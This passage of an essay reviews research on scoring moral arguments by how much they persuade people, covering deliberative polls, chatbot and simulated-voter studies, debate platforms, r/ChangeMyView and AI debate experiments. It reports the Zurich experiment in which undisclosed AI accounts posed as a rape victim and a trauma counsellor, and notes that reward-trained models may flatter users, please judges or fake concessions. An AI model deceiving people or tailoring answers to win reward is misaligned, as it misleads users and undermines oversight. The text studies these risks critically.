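Between 34% and 56% of people, depending on the scenario, began with a rating of 0 or 10. Groups whose members were further apart agreed less often. Among the divided groups, those with evenly spread ratings, with somebody in the middle, agreed more often than those with two people on one side and one on the other. We would expect the opposite if people had been giving in to a majority. Groups agreed most often when the person in the middle was confident and the people at the extremes were not. The researchers call these confident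 moderates "confident grays". The middle person's first rating had more influence on the group's answer than either of the others.

The private ratings suggest that people weren't agreeing only to be polite. In groups that agreed, a person at one extreme moved towards the view of the person at the other, whose initial rating had a weight of 0.33 in the first person's revised rating. The weight was 0.01 in groups that failed to agree, and about zero in artificial groups assembled from 98 students who had rated the scenarios twice without discussing them. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to be confident or moderate, so they can't rule out that such people differ in some other way that helps a group agree.

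Two minutes of discussion made a group's average opinion more extreme in 41.1% of the debates and less extreme in 42.5%. The moderating shifts were larger (1.49 points against 1.11), but by my arithmetic the net move would be less than a fifth of a point toward moderation. Mixing people with different views therefore isn't enough to reproduce what happened in Dallas.

The outcome also depended on who happened to be in the group. Navajas and colleagues give the example of three people who start at 0, 9 and 10. Their average is 6.3, but the person in the middle is at 9, so a group that follows its middle member becomes more extreme. If someone at 5 replaced that person, the group would probably settle near 5. Neither answer has a better claim to be right about abortion, and a score based on what the group agreed would partly measure who was in it.

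Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is the best-known case of organised deliberation on abortion. Its 99 members, chosen to resemble the population, heard evidence over several weekends. In April 2017, 64% of those voting recommended that abortion be legal for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a May 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the referendum asked only whether parliament should be free to legislate. Their closeness suggests that the assembly's conclusions were not far from what the wider public would accept. It doesn't show that deliberation changed anyone's mind, since the members voted only at the end. It also doesn't show that either majority was right, because an opponent of abortion could accept all these numbers and think that the assembly and the electorate had made the same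 mistake.

### Comparing chatbots with the polls

DeliberationBench tests whether conversations with AI change people's opinions as deliberative polls do. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics that participants in four earlier polls had discussed. They recruited 4,088 Americans and asked each for their views on proposals from one topic. Three quarters of the recruits then discussed that topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, while the rest talked to a model about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to use the model as a discussion partner. The conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average.

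About 44% of the people who discussed a proposal said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so it depended on the subject of the conversation and not only on using a chatbot.

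The models changed participants' opinions by about the same amount, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures, including how accurate and enjoyable it seemed. A user's satisfaction with a conversation may therefore be a poor indicator of how it influenced them.

The polls reduced the spread of opinion, measured by its standard deviation, by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. After the AI conversations, the spread rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot ones. This increase was statistically significant, but its difference from the change in the control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have caused it. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, whereas the AI conversations barely changed it (+0.03).

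An invented example shows how the averages can match while the changes underneath them don't. Suppose equal numbers of people support and oppose a proposal:

| | Before | After a poll | After AI conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' average | 8.0 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Opponents' average | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Everyone's average | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The benchmark's main comparison would treat these two results as identical, even though the two sides have moved towards each other in the poll and are surer of their original views after the AI conversations.

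Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may be more likely than a room full of opponents to tell users what they want to hear. If they are right, a model could score well while flattering everyone, which is another reason for their warning against training on the benchmark. They also point out that a model might sometimes do better than a poll, for example by supplying a fact the participants never heard. It would then be a mistake to penalise the model for differing from the poll, so they would rather people investigate each large divergence.

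It is also unclear how well the benchmark's results apply to moral questions. More than half of its proposals concern chatbot design, such as whether chatbots should be predictable or whether users may have romantic relationships with them. The rest are about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. Some of these involve values, but none resembles assisted dying, where many people's views rest on religious belief. Hewitt and colleagues say the polls' moderating effect is found on complex policy matters rather than on symbolic issues tied to people's identities.

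### Simulated voters

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, so a developer who wanted to score arguments by their effect on a deliberating public would be tempted to simulate the public. Wali and Tayyab tested this in September 2026 by giving language models the demographic details of the 526 participants in America in One Room. They asked each simulated voter the poll's original questions before and after a balanced briefing.

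They looked most closely at five questions about people on the other side of politics, such as whether those people are thinking clearly. A positive number means more hostility afterwards:

| | Change on the 0–10 scale |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Real voters had become less hostile, but GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile. Hostility fell five to seven times as much among voters simulated by three other models as it had among real voters, and it hardly changed among DeepSeek's.

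Wali and Tayyab also replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. So more than half of Gemini's apparent response to the briefing would have occurred if its voters had read unrelated articles instead. Relative to that baseline, the political briefing lowered hostility by about 0.6 points in Gemini and raised it by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1.

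The real participants had a weekend of discussion and expert answers as well as the briefing, which put the models at a disadvantage in one respect. Letting the simulated voters exchange views brought GPT-5.1 closer to the human result but made Gemini overshoot by a factor of 18 instead of 6.5. GPT-5.1 also did better on policy questions, moving in the wrong direction on 26% of them, compared with four of the five questions about opponents. Newer models may do better. But a model trained to persuade simulated voters like these would learn what changes their simulated opinions, not necessarily what changes the opinions of real people. The results also differ so much between simulators that the choice of simulator could decide which arguments win.

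### What a shift after deliberation shows

Some of the opinion changes in America in One Room look like learning. Democrats who became less supportive of the $15 minimum wage talked about how conditions differ between regions, and on other economic proposals they worried about the cost. Someone persuaded by these points may rate a policy lower without changing her moral view. She may care about low-paid workers as much as before but doubt that the policy is the way to help them. Similarly, a person could turn against an assisted dying bill because she learned that its safeguards were weak, while still thinking that people have a right to choose.

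A shift might instead mean that people had made their views more consistent, as Kumar and Campbell's account of moral progress would suggest. Ratings of separate policies are a poor test of this. Researchers could ask about matched cases before and after the discussion, such as whether a patient may refuse life support and whether she may ask for a lethal drug. They could then check whether people who first treated the cases differently had changed one answer or found a reason for the difference. Even then, consistency would be a modest achievement, because a group in Boulder and a group in Colorado Springs could both become perfectly consistent and still contradict each other.

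Social influence is the hardest explanation to exclude. A confidential questionnaire protects people who privately disagree with their group, but it can't show when someone has sincerely adopted a view because everyone around her held it. The return to earlier opinions after ten months fits this explanation, since the participants had left the group, but it fits forgetting equally well.

To call a shift moral improvement, someone has to say which direction is better. Many people would say that the Republicans who became more willing to admit refugees had learned to give strangers their due. Others would say that a weekend of sympathetic stories had made them neglect what they owe their fellow citizens. The two sides could still disagree about this even if they agreed that the briefing was balanced, the moderators were neutral and the average fell by 2.33 points.

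## What debate platforms and persuasion contests have found

Some websites score individual arguments, which a deliberative poll can't do, and some public debates and contests score each side. Many of the disputes are moral, so these scores give some idea of what people reward when they judge arguments for themselves.

### Impact votes on Kialo

Kialo is a website where users build a debate as a tree. Each tree starts with a thesis, for instance that torturing prisoners is an acceptable way to interrogate them. Users place every other claim directly beneath the claim it supports or opposes, so each path down the tree follows one line of reasoning. Moderators require each entry to be a self-contained claim with a reason behind it. In the 1,560 debates that *GraphNLI* (2022) draws on, supporting claims usually make up 40% to 60% of the tree, so a reader sees arguments for both sides.

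Users can also vote on a claim's impact, from 0 to 4. Kialo Edu's *About Voting*, a help page for the classroom version, defines impact as veracity plus relevance, meaning how convincing the claim is and how much it bears on the claim above it. It asks voters to put aside which side they are on. An impact vote therefore rates an argument's force, not whether it changed the voter's mind. A supporter of torture can give an argument against it the top rating and still support torture. This is an advantage over a conversion rate, which would be zero for a good argument that changes nobody's mind.

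Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020), in *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, collected 47,219 claims on 741 topics, with almost 242,000 votes rating the claims' impact. Voters often disagreed. About 15,000 claims had at least five votes, and more than 60% of voters chose the same rating on only 29% of those claims. Merging the two highest ratings into one and the two lowest into another raised the figure to 49%.

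Durmus and colleagues then trained models to predict whether voters would find a claim impactful, middling or not impactful. On a measure where 100 is perfect, always guessing the most common answer scored 25. A model given only the claim's text scored 52, and one also given the three claims above it scored 56. Using only the votes on the parent claim, with no text, scored 47. Some claims appeared in more than one place and got different ratings. So the votes rate a claim in its context, which is reasonable, since relevance is half of the definition of impact.

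The influence of the parent claim is harder to interpret. Good lines of reasoning may attract good claims, or voters who like a branch may approve of everything on it. Kialo Edu warns that people who can see earlier votes may follow the crowd, or exaggerate their own votes to cancel out ratings they disagree with.

Using the same votes, Liu, Ou and colleagues found in *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) that whether a claim supported or opposed its parent made little difference. Claims that gave an example or restated the parent did better. The finding about examples is shaky because it rests on 99 cases identified by a program that was right only 58% of the time in tests. The finding about restatement, if correct, is slightly worrying because a restatement mostly adds emphasis.

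None of these studies reports a conversion rate, and there seem to be no good public data for calculating one. Kialo users can also vote on the thesis, so the platform could in principle compare a person's vote before and after reading the tree. That comparison still wouldn't show which claim had changed the person's mind.

### Deltas on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum for people who accept that they may be wrong about something. The original poster states a view and gives reasons for it in at least 500 characters. Anyone may reply, and each direct reply must challenge some part of the view. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta and explains what changed. A program confirms the delta and keeps a leaderboard.

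A delta records a change of mind and credits it to a particular reply, which makes it the closest thing to a persuasion score in everyday use. But posters may give one when they abandon their view, qualify it or merely admit that somebody made a good point, three responses that *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) distinguishes. The share of posters who give deltas therefore overstates the share who abandon their view.

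The first large study, *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), covered more than 20,000 discussions on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum from January 2013 to August 2015. Even there, nobody changed the poster's view in about 70% of the busier discussions.

When at least ten people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely as the tenth to win a delta. Early replies also did better among people challenging a view for the first time, so experienced users replying sooner doesn't fully explain the difference. Some back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but by a challenger's fifth reply the success rate was about one in 3,000. If a developer used deltas as a reward, the same argument might earn much more as the second reply than as the tenth.

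To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each winning argument with a similarly worded losing one from the same discussion. Choosing the longer opening reply picked the winner about 60% of the time. Comparing each reply's vocabulary with the original post's raised this to 65%. Winning replies used more words that weren't in the original post, which may mean they raised new considerations. They also included more links and used calmer language. These are correlations, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of the features caused the deltas.

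People who tried to change at least 16 views didn't get better at it over time. They may have moved on to harder posts, or they may have learned very little about persuasion from occasional deltas. A model in training could get feedback on far more attempts.

### Concession and common ground

Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 of the discussions that Tan's team had collected. They had a language model label each reply with any of ten strategies and then estimated how each strategy was related to winning a delta:

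| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting attention | −0.48 |

A positive number means that replies using the strategy were more likely to succeed. (The size of each effect depends on how likely a delta already looked, so the signs are easier to interpret than the sizes.)

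In one discussion, the poster thought a well-paid job you dislike was better than a badly paid one you enjoy. A challenger who began by telling the poster what was wrong with their thinking did not change the poster's mind. Another challenger agreed that going from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably make a person happier even if the new job was dull, then argued that extra money matters less once you are comfortable. The discussion that followed earned a delta.

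A companion paper by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, *Change My View*, explains this with a small model. Suppose two people's views on a claim $P$ depend on a background belief $M$. The gap between them on $P$ is then

$$\big[\Pr(P \mid M) - \Pr(P \mid \neg M)\big] \times \big|\Pr\nolimits_A(M) - \Pr\nolimits_B(M)\big|$$

Let $P$ be the claim that assisted dying should be legal and $M$ the belief that doctors can recognise when a patient is under pressure. Suppose two people would each be 80% confident in $P$ if $M$ were true and 30% if it were false. If the first is 90% sure of $M$ and the second 30%, they differ by 30 points on $P$. If the second person's confidence in $M$ rises to 60%, the difference falls to 15 points. On this account, conceding a point enlarges their common ground, and later evidence then moves them in more similar ways.

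The companion paper also argues, too strongly, that narrowing the gap on $M$ guarantees a proportional narrowing on $P$ whatever evidence arrives later. If two people are 99.9% and 90% sure of $M$ and then meet evidence 100 times likelier if $M$ is false, they end up at about 91% and 8%, so a gap of about 10 percentage points in their background beliefs grows to about 83.

The statistics also have other possible explanations, since concession may be more common in polite replies or on topics where people are easier to persuade. Only 200 of the model's labels were checked by hand, and the replies it labelled as logical reasoning may include some that mention evidence without using it well. The discussions are the ones Tan and colleagues released, so this is not a fresh test of the forum. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) relies on that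 collection too, so much of what researchers believe about deltas comes from the same few years of one forum.

The result about concession is ambiguous for a supervisor. Someone who admits what is right in an opponent's view is often arguing better and more honestly. But a model trained to win deltas would learn to open with a concession whether or not the opponent had a point, and the supervisor couldn't tell from a delta whether the concession was warranted.

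The people who post are far from typical. They are fluent in English and have volunteered to hear the other side. Freeborn and colleagues note that polarising political topics are under-represented, and someone who is certain about abortion has little reason to post about it there. Results from people who have invited an argument may not apply to people who haven't. In the eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion, hidden arguments shifted ordinary chatbot users' views only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

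### The University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView without disclosing it. Their draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, says they randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the post. A personalised reply also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, an AI judge picked the best, and a researcher reviewed it for harmful content.

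| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The comparison with human users is rough. The researchers didn't assign people to posts, so a hurried two-line comment counted as much in the human figure as a careful one, whereas each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts. They also replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those that were later deleted. Still, only about 2% of the forum's regular users had a higher success rate than the generic replies.

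The model trained on winning comments did worst of the three, perhaps because it imitated the forum's style or because the other two kinds of reply drew on several models. Copying arguments that once changed minds is also different from searching for arguments that will change them now.

The experiment also produced some of the clearest examples of why deltas are a poor guide to honest argument. The moderators' announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Personal testimony carries weight in moral arguments because the speaker has lived through something the listener hasn't, but these accounts had no such experience. The abstract gives no separate success rate for replies with invented identities, so we can't tell how much the lies helped. It does report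 that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments.

The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. According to Swissinfo, the commission had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, worried that people may stop taking part in the forum if they think they are arguing with bots.

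The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

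The moderators contrasted this with OpenAI, which measured its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That approach deceives nobody, but the original posters never see the AI's replies, so they can't award deltas, and someone else has to judge how persuasive the replies are. The result, like Kialo's votes, is a rating of force. That matters because people in Costello and colleagues' first experiment rated the case for conspiracy theories as stronger than the case against them.

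### Oxford-style debates

In Oxford-style debates, each side is scored as a whole by its net swing in audience votes. Zhang and colleagues studied 108 Intelligence Squared debates and found that, in the discussion after the opening speeches, winners took up their opponents' points, while losers spent more of the time promoting their own. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of persuasion scores, although a side can take up a point without answering it well.

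The scoring rule is easy to cheat. Suppose 400 people attend, and the side in favour honestly gains 5 percentage points while the side against gains 8. If 13 supporters of the motion pretend to be undecided in the opening vote and then vote sincerely, they add 3.25 points to their side's gain and it wins. Seven are enough if they pretend to be opponents, because each lie also takes a quarter of a point from the other side's gain. A conversion rate would exclude those who pretended to be undecided but count every pretended opponent as a convert.

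Unequal starting support can decide a debate even when everyone votes honestly. Imagine that each side wins over 20% of the other's supporters and half of the undecided:

| | In favour | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening vote | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Closing vote | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Net swing | +3.5 | +21.5 | |

The two sides were equally persuasive, yet the side against wins by 18 points because it had four times as many opponents to convert. If $F$ and $A$ are the opening shares in favour and against, and $c$ is the conversion rate both sides achieve, the side in favour leads by

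$$2c\,(A - F)$$

which is negative whenever it starts ahead. To win this debate without converting more opponents, it would have to win over more than 86% of the undecided. A developer who rewarded net swing would therefore be paying a model partly for being given the unpopular side. Assigning sides at random would make this fair on average over many debates, but it wouldn't make the score of any single argument more accurate.

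### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that gave people months to change their minds, rather than the evening a debate audience gets. Its 169 participants estimated the risk of disasters such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and runaway AI. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions, and 80 were experts, many of them on the risks in question. They made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading other teams' reasoning. The tournament rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

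In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues reported these median estimates from the end of the tournament:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Humans go extinct | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% (AI experts) |

The two groups had exchanged millions of words, but their views barely converged, least of all on AI. Their estimates of the risk differed nearly eightfold, so they can't both have been right. If one group had the better arguments, those arguments hardly moved the other group and would have scored close to zero on persuasion.

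One explanation is that the incentives were weak, since nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100. Another is that many of the experts had chosen their field because they were already worried, so they had heard most of the objections before the tournament and kept their views. A third is that the two groups disagreed about background assumptions, such as how far to trust a theoretical argument about something that has never happened. In that case, Freeborn and colleagues' model would predict little convergence, because the groups would keep interpreting the same evidence differently.

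A follow-up in 2023 supports the third explanation. The institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical work through their disagreement for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, misunderstanding no longer seemed to be the main obstacle to agreement.

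Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%, so both groups had badly underestimated AI, though the experts less so. The months the groups spent trying to persuade each other had not shown which was closer to the truth on this question, which became clear only when the result came in three years later.

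## Whether results from factual questions carry over to moral ones

Future events could settle some of what the tournament's forecasters disagreed about, while none will settle whether it is wrong to eat farmed fish. But people who argue about eating fish also make checkable claims, so experiments on factual questions may show how a persuasion score would behave in that part of the dispute.

### Taking a moral dispute apart

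Suppose someone argues that eating farmed fish is wrong because the fish suffer and our enjoyment of the taste doesn't justify it. The factual part is that fish feel pain and that farms cause them a lot of it. The value part is that their pain outweighs what people gain from eating them. Consistency also matters, because a listener who thinks it would be wrong to treat dogs this way has to say the same about fish or name a difference that matters.

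| Part | Question | What could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Do fish feel pain? | Research on fish, and the score's record on similar questions with known answers |
| Consistency | Does the listener judge fish and dogs by the same rule? | Her own answers about matched cases |
| Value | How much does a fish's pain count against the benefits of eating it? | Nothing independent of people's moral views |

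Even the factual part is harder to settle than a quiz question. Biologists can study how fish react to injury, but whether the fish feel anything is partly a philosophical problem. The consistency check doesn't show which of two conflicting answers the listener should change. Somebody also has to decide whether the cases really are alike, which may itself be a moral judgment.

A rating of the conclusion mixes all of this together. Suppose a listener objects to eating farmed fish when

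$$p \times w > b$$

where $p$ is her probability that fish feel pain, $w$ is how bad she thinks fish farming is if they do, and $b$ is the benefit of eating them. She starts with $p = 0.3$, $w = 2$ and $b = 1$, so the left side is 0.6 and she has no objection. Evidence about fish nerves could raise $p$ to 0.6, or a comparison with dogs could raise $w$ to 4. Either would bring the left side to 1.2 and convert her, so the two arguments would get the same score, although a biologist could check only the first.

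Researchers would learn more by asking the listener about each part of her view before and after the argument. If her view of eating fish changed but her beliefs about pain didn't, results from factual questions would do little to explain why. An AI procedure might help to locate the disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models examine the evidence together and either agree or isolate the crux of their dispute. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. With fish, such a procedure might show that both sides agree about pain and disagree only about how much it matters, but it couldn't settle how much it should matter.

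*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* describes a way to check moral arguments without an answer key. An AI judge identifies the kind of argument behind a model's verdict and asks the standard critical questions for that kind. Two AI judges then score whether the model's replies are believable, relevant and sufficient. In a trial with nine models and 200 ambiguous dilemmas, the method caught false premises and self-contradictions. It doesn't favour any verdict, so a defence based on consequences and an opposing one based on duty can both score well. It is therefore a useful check on facts and consistency, but it doesn't settle disagreements about values.

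### What a changed mind would be evidence of

What a changed mind shows about values depends on what makes a moral claim true, and philosophers disagree about that.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes. If they are right, a changed mind is evidence about the ethics of eating fish only if people's reactions to arguments tend to match those facts. A realist can say that people use the same abilities on moral questions as on factual ones, such as noticing a contradiction or an irrelevant premise. She could also propose testing whether arguments for the right answer score higher on moral questions that are no longer contested, such as slavery. But people are already sure about slavery, and Jones and colleagues found that the truth's advantage came largely from listeners who were confident enough to resist a falsehood. The scoring could therefore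 work for slavery and fail for eating fish, which many people have hardly thought about.

Other philosophers think a moral claim is true if people would accept it after thinking it through under good conditions, which is close to the view behind the defence of market making. A persuasion score has its best chance of tracking moral truth if this view is right, but only when the change of mind came from reflection. If the listener took a chatbot's word for it, or would have answered differently had the examples come in another order, her change of mind is weak evidence of what she would accept on reflection.

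Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to an outlook, such as the basic commitments of a person or a culture. This would explain why two people can agree on every fact about fish and still disagree about eating them. On this view, someone who changes her mind may have discovered what her own outlook implies, as when a person who already objects to causing needless pain learns that fish feel it. But if an argument moves her to a different outlook, the change is no evidence that the new outlook is better. A relativist could use the score among people who share an outlook, provided the arguments didn't change that outlook.

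### AI debates on moral questions

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. To test this without an answer key, Carro and colleagues counted a model as lying when it defended a view it didn't hold. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions several times, with different wordings, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. The models then argued both sides before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

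The models may have done better when defending their own view because the judge already agreed with them, so their advantage may not support the premise. Models often share moral opinions. For instance, when keeping a promise would mean breaking the law, all four chose the law. If the judge shared these opinions, a debater defending its own view was also defending the judge's. Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's beliefs, but suggest doing so in future experiments.

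Some of the questions were also easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, so it would be surprising if the honest answer had lost. When two models debated a question simultaneously and then swapped sides, only 185 of 870 match-ups had an overall winner. The rest were ties, presumably because the same side usually won whichever model argued for it.

Even if sincere debaters have an advantage, sincerity is a poor substitute for truth on moral questions. In the debates about science-fiction stories, the debaters had read the story, so their beliefs were good evidence of what happened in it. A model's opinion about fish, however, comes from its training. If all the models had picked up the same mistake, debate would favour the mistake, because the debater arguing against it would be the insincere one.

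The premise also has to be reconciled with the fact that GPT-5 rated arguments against a model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that what is true of human liars applies to AI. A debater may also explain more when it expects resistance.

The models' tendency to choose the judge's side is also a problem for debate. Carro and colleagues described a fictitious judge to the models but told the real judge to be objective, so the experiment shows that models try to please a judge, but not that doing so helps them win. Without the description, models rarely abandoned their own view. A model in training wouldn't need a description, because it would learn what its judge likes from the rewards. If both debaters would rather defend the judge's opinion, the other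 side may never get a sincere advocate.

The advantage of speaking second is easier to deal with. Nobody can answer the second speaker's last word, but researchers can remove this advantage by having both sides write at once. They can discover such a bias without an answer key by comparing debate formats. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) similarly reports that in debates on 1,000 everyday dilemmas, how often models revised their verdicts depended heavily on the format.

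### Taking advice or weighing reasons

It is sensible to take a physicist's word about a state of matter, but many philosophers find it odd to take a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three experiments to test whether people who follow an AI's moral advice weigh its reasons or defer to it.

The experiments used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell your uncle a laptop for the $200 you agreed on after discovering that you could get $300 online. Participants in Britain rated what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. In the first experiment, everyone read advice written by GPT-4o, but half of them thought a philosopher had written it. People who read generous advice gave answers about 14 points more generous than people who read selfish advice,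 and the supposed author made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, 490 people first tried a chatbot that gave either useful or useless advice. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated it far lower, yet its later advice about the dilemma influenced them as much as the useful version's did. Stafford's argument that unreliable sources lose their influence did not hold here, although the later advice was sensible in both cases and people may have judged it on its merits.

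In the third experiment, a chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people, with sensible reasons, absurd reasons or none. A recommendation without reasons, padded with a description of the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards selfishness. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, moved them about 7 points the other way. Sensible reasons did not work significantly better than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the advice unless something looks obviously wrong with it.

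The reasons may still have had some effect. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons, and a rough calculation puts the reasons' contribution between −1 and +7 points. Even the recommendation without added reasons mentioned that the laptop would sell for more online, which is the main selfish reason. Still, a recommendation alone seems to have produced most of the effect.

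If researchers score an argument by comparing it with saying nothing, they credit it with all 10 points, including about 7 that it gets just for taking a side. Comparing it with a bare recommendation would remove those points. Asking people what convinced them would be less reliable, because participants who got sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them think again, even though their answers hadn't moved significantly further.

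### A class on eating meat

Moral arguments can have more effect when people have time to read and discuss them. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at a California university between a lesson on meat and one on charitable giving. Students in the meat group read the philosopher James Rachels's argument that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film with footage from factory farms.

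Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group, so students were not just telling their teachers what they wanted to hear. But opinions and purchases were only weakly correlated (−0.13), so the changes in stated views and in purchases may have had different causes.

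The researchers disagreed about the cause. Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role, according to Scientific American. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

A follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), strengthened the case that arguments caused the change. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and showing the film made no difference. Meat purchases fell from 30% to 21% of all purchases among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't, and the drop was similar whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian. Social influence probably still played some part, since 31% of students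 whose assistants had said they were vegetarians pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, compared with 20% of those whose assistants had said they weren't.

Even if the argument caused most of the change, it may have done so through its factual part. Rachels describes what happens on farms as well as saying how much it matters, so students could have learned the facts and applied values they already had. The charity lesson, which used Singer's well-known argument against spending on luxuries, seems to have moved opinion away from his conclusion. A persuasion score would therefore rank Rachels's argument far above Singer's. Rachels's argument might be better, or students might just find it easier to give up some meat than to give away their money.

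### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose meat as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better. Such agreement among experts is a questionable substitute for an answer key, because experts' moral judgments depend on details that shouldn't matter.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, either by switching it to a track where it would kill one person or by pushing someone in front of it. When the switch came first, 24% of participants rated the two actions as morally equivalent. When the push came first, 45% did. The order affected philosophers about as much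 as everyone else. Among ethics specialists, the figures were 26% and 56%, including responses to a version with a trapdoor instead of a push. Making people pause and consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effect.

This weakens the consistency check. If the order of two cases decides whether people treat them as alike, a persuader who chooses the order can make the same listener see either a contradiction or a distinction. Order may also affect people's general principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. In the later experiment, though, order had no detectable effect on whether they thought harming someone as a means was worse than harming someone as a side effect.

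Horvath and Wiegmann tested five other biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* and found a significant effect on philosophers in only one case, where the wording emphasised either deaths or lives saved. Laypeople were also swayed in a second case, but that difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. A reader objected that intuitions reveal people's own commitments, not moral truths. The researchers replied that biases would still be a problem because they would hide people's commitments from them. This reply also applies to the view that moral truth is what people would accept on reflection.

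Wording and order affect other judgments too, so none of this proves that people judge moral questions worse than factual ones. An opponent could also present the cases in the reverse order. But on a factual question, researchers can find out which order leads more people to the right answer.

### How much carries over

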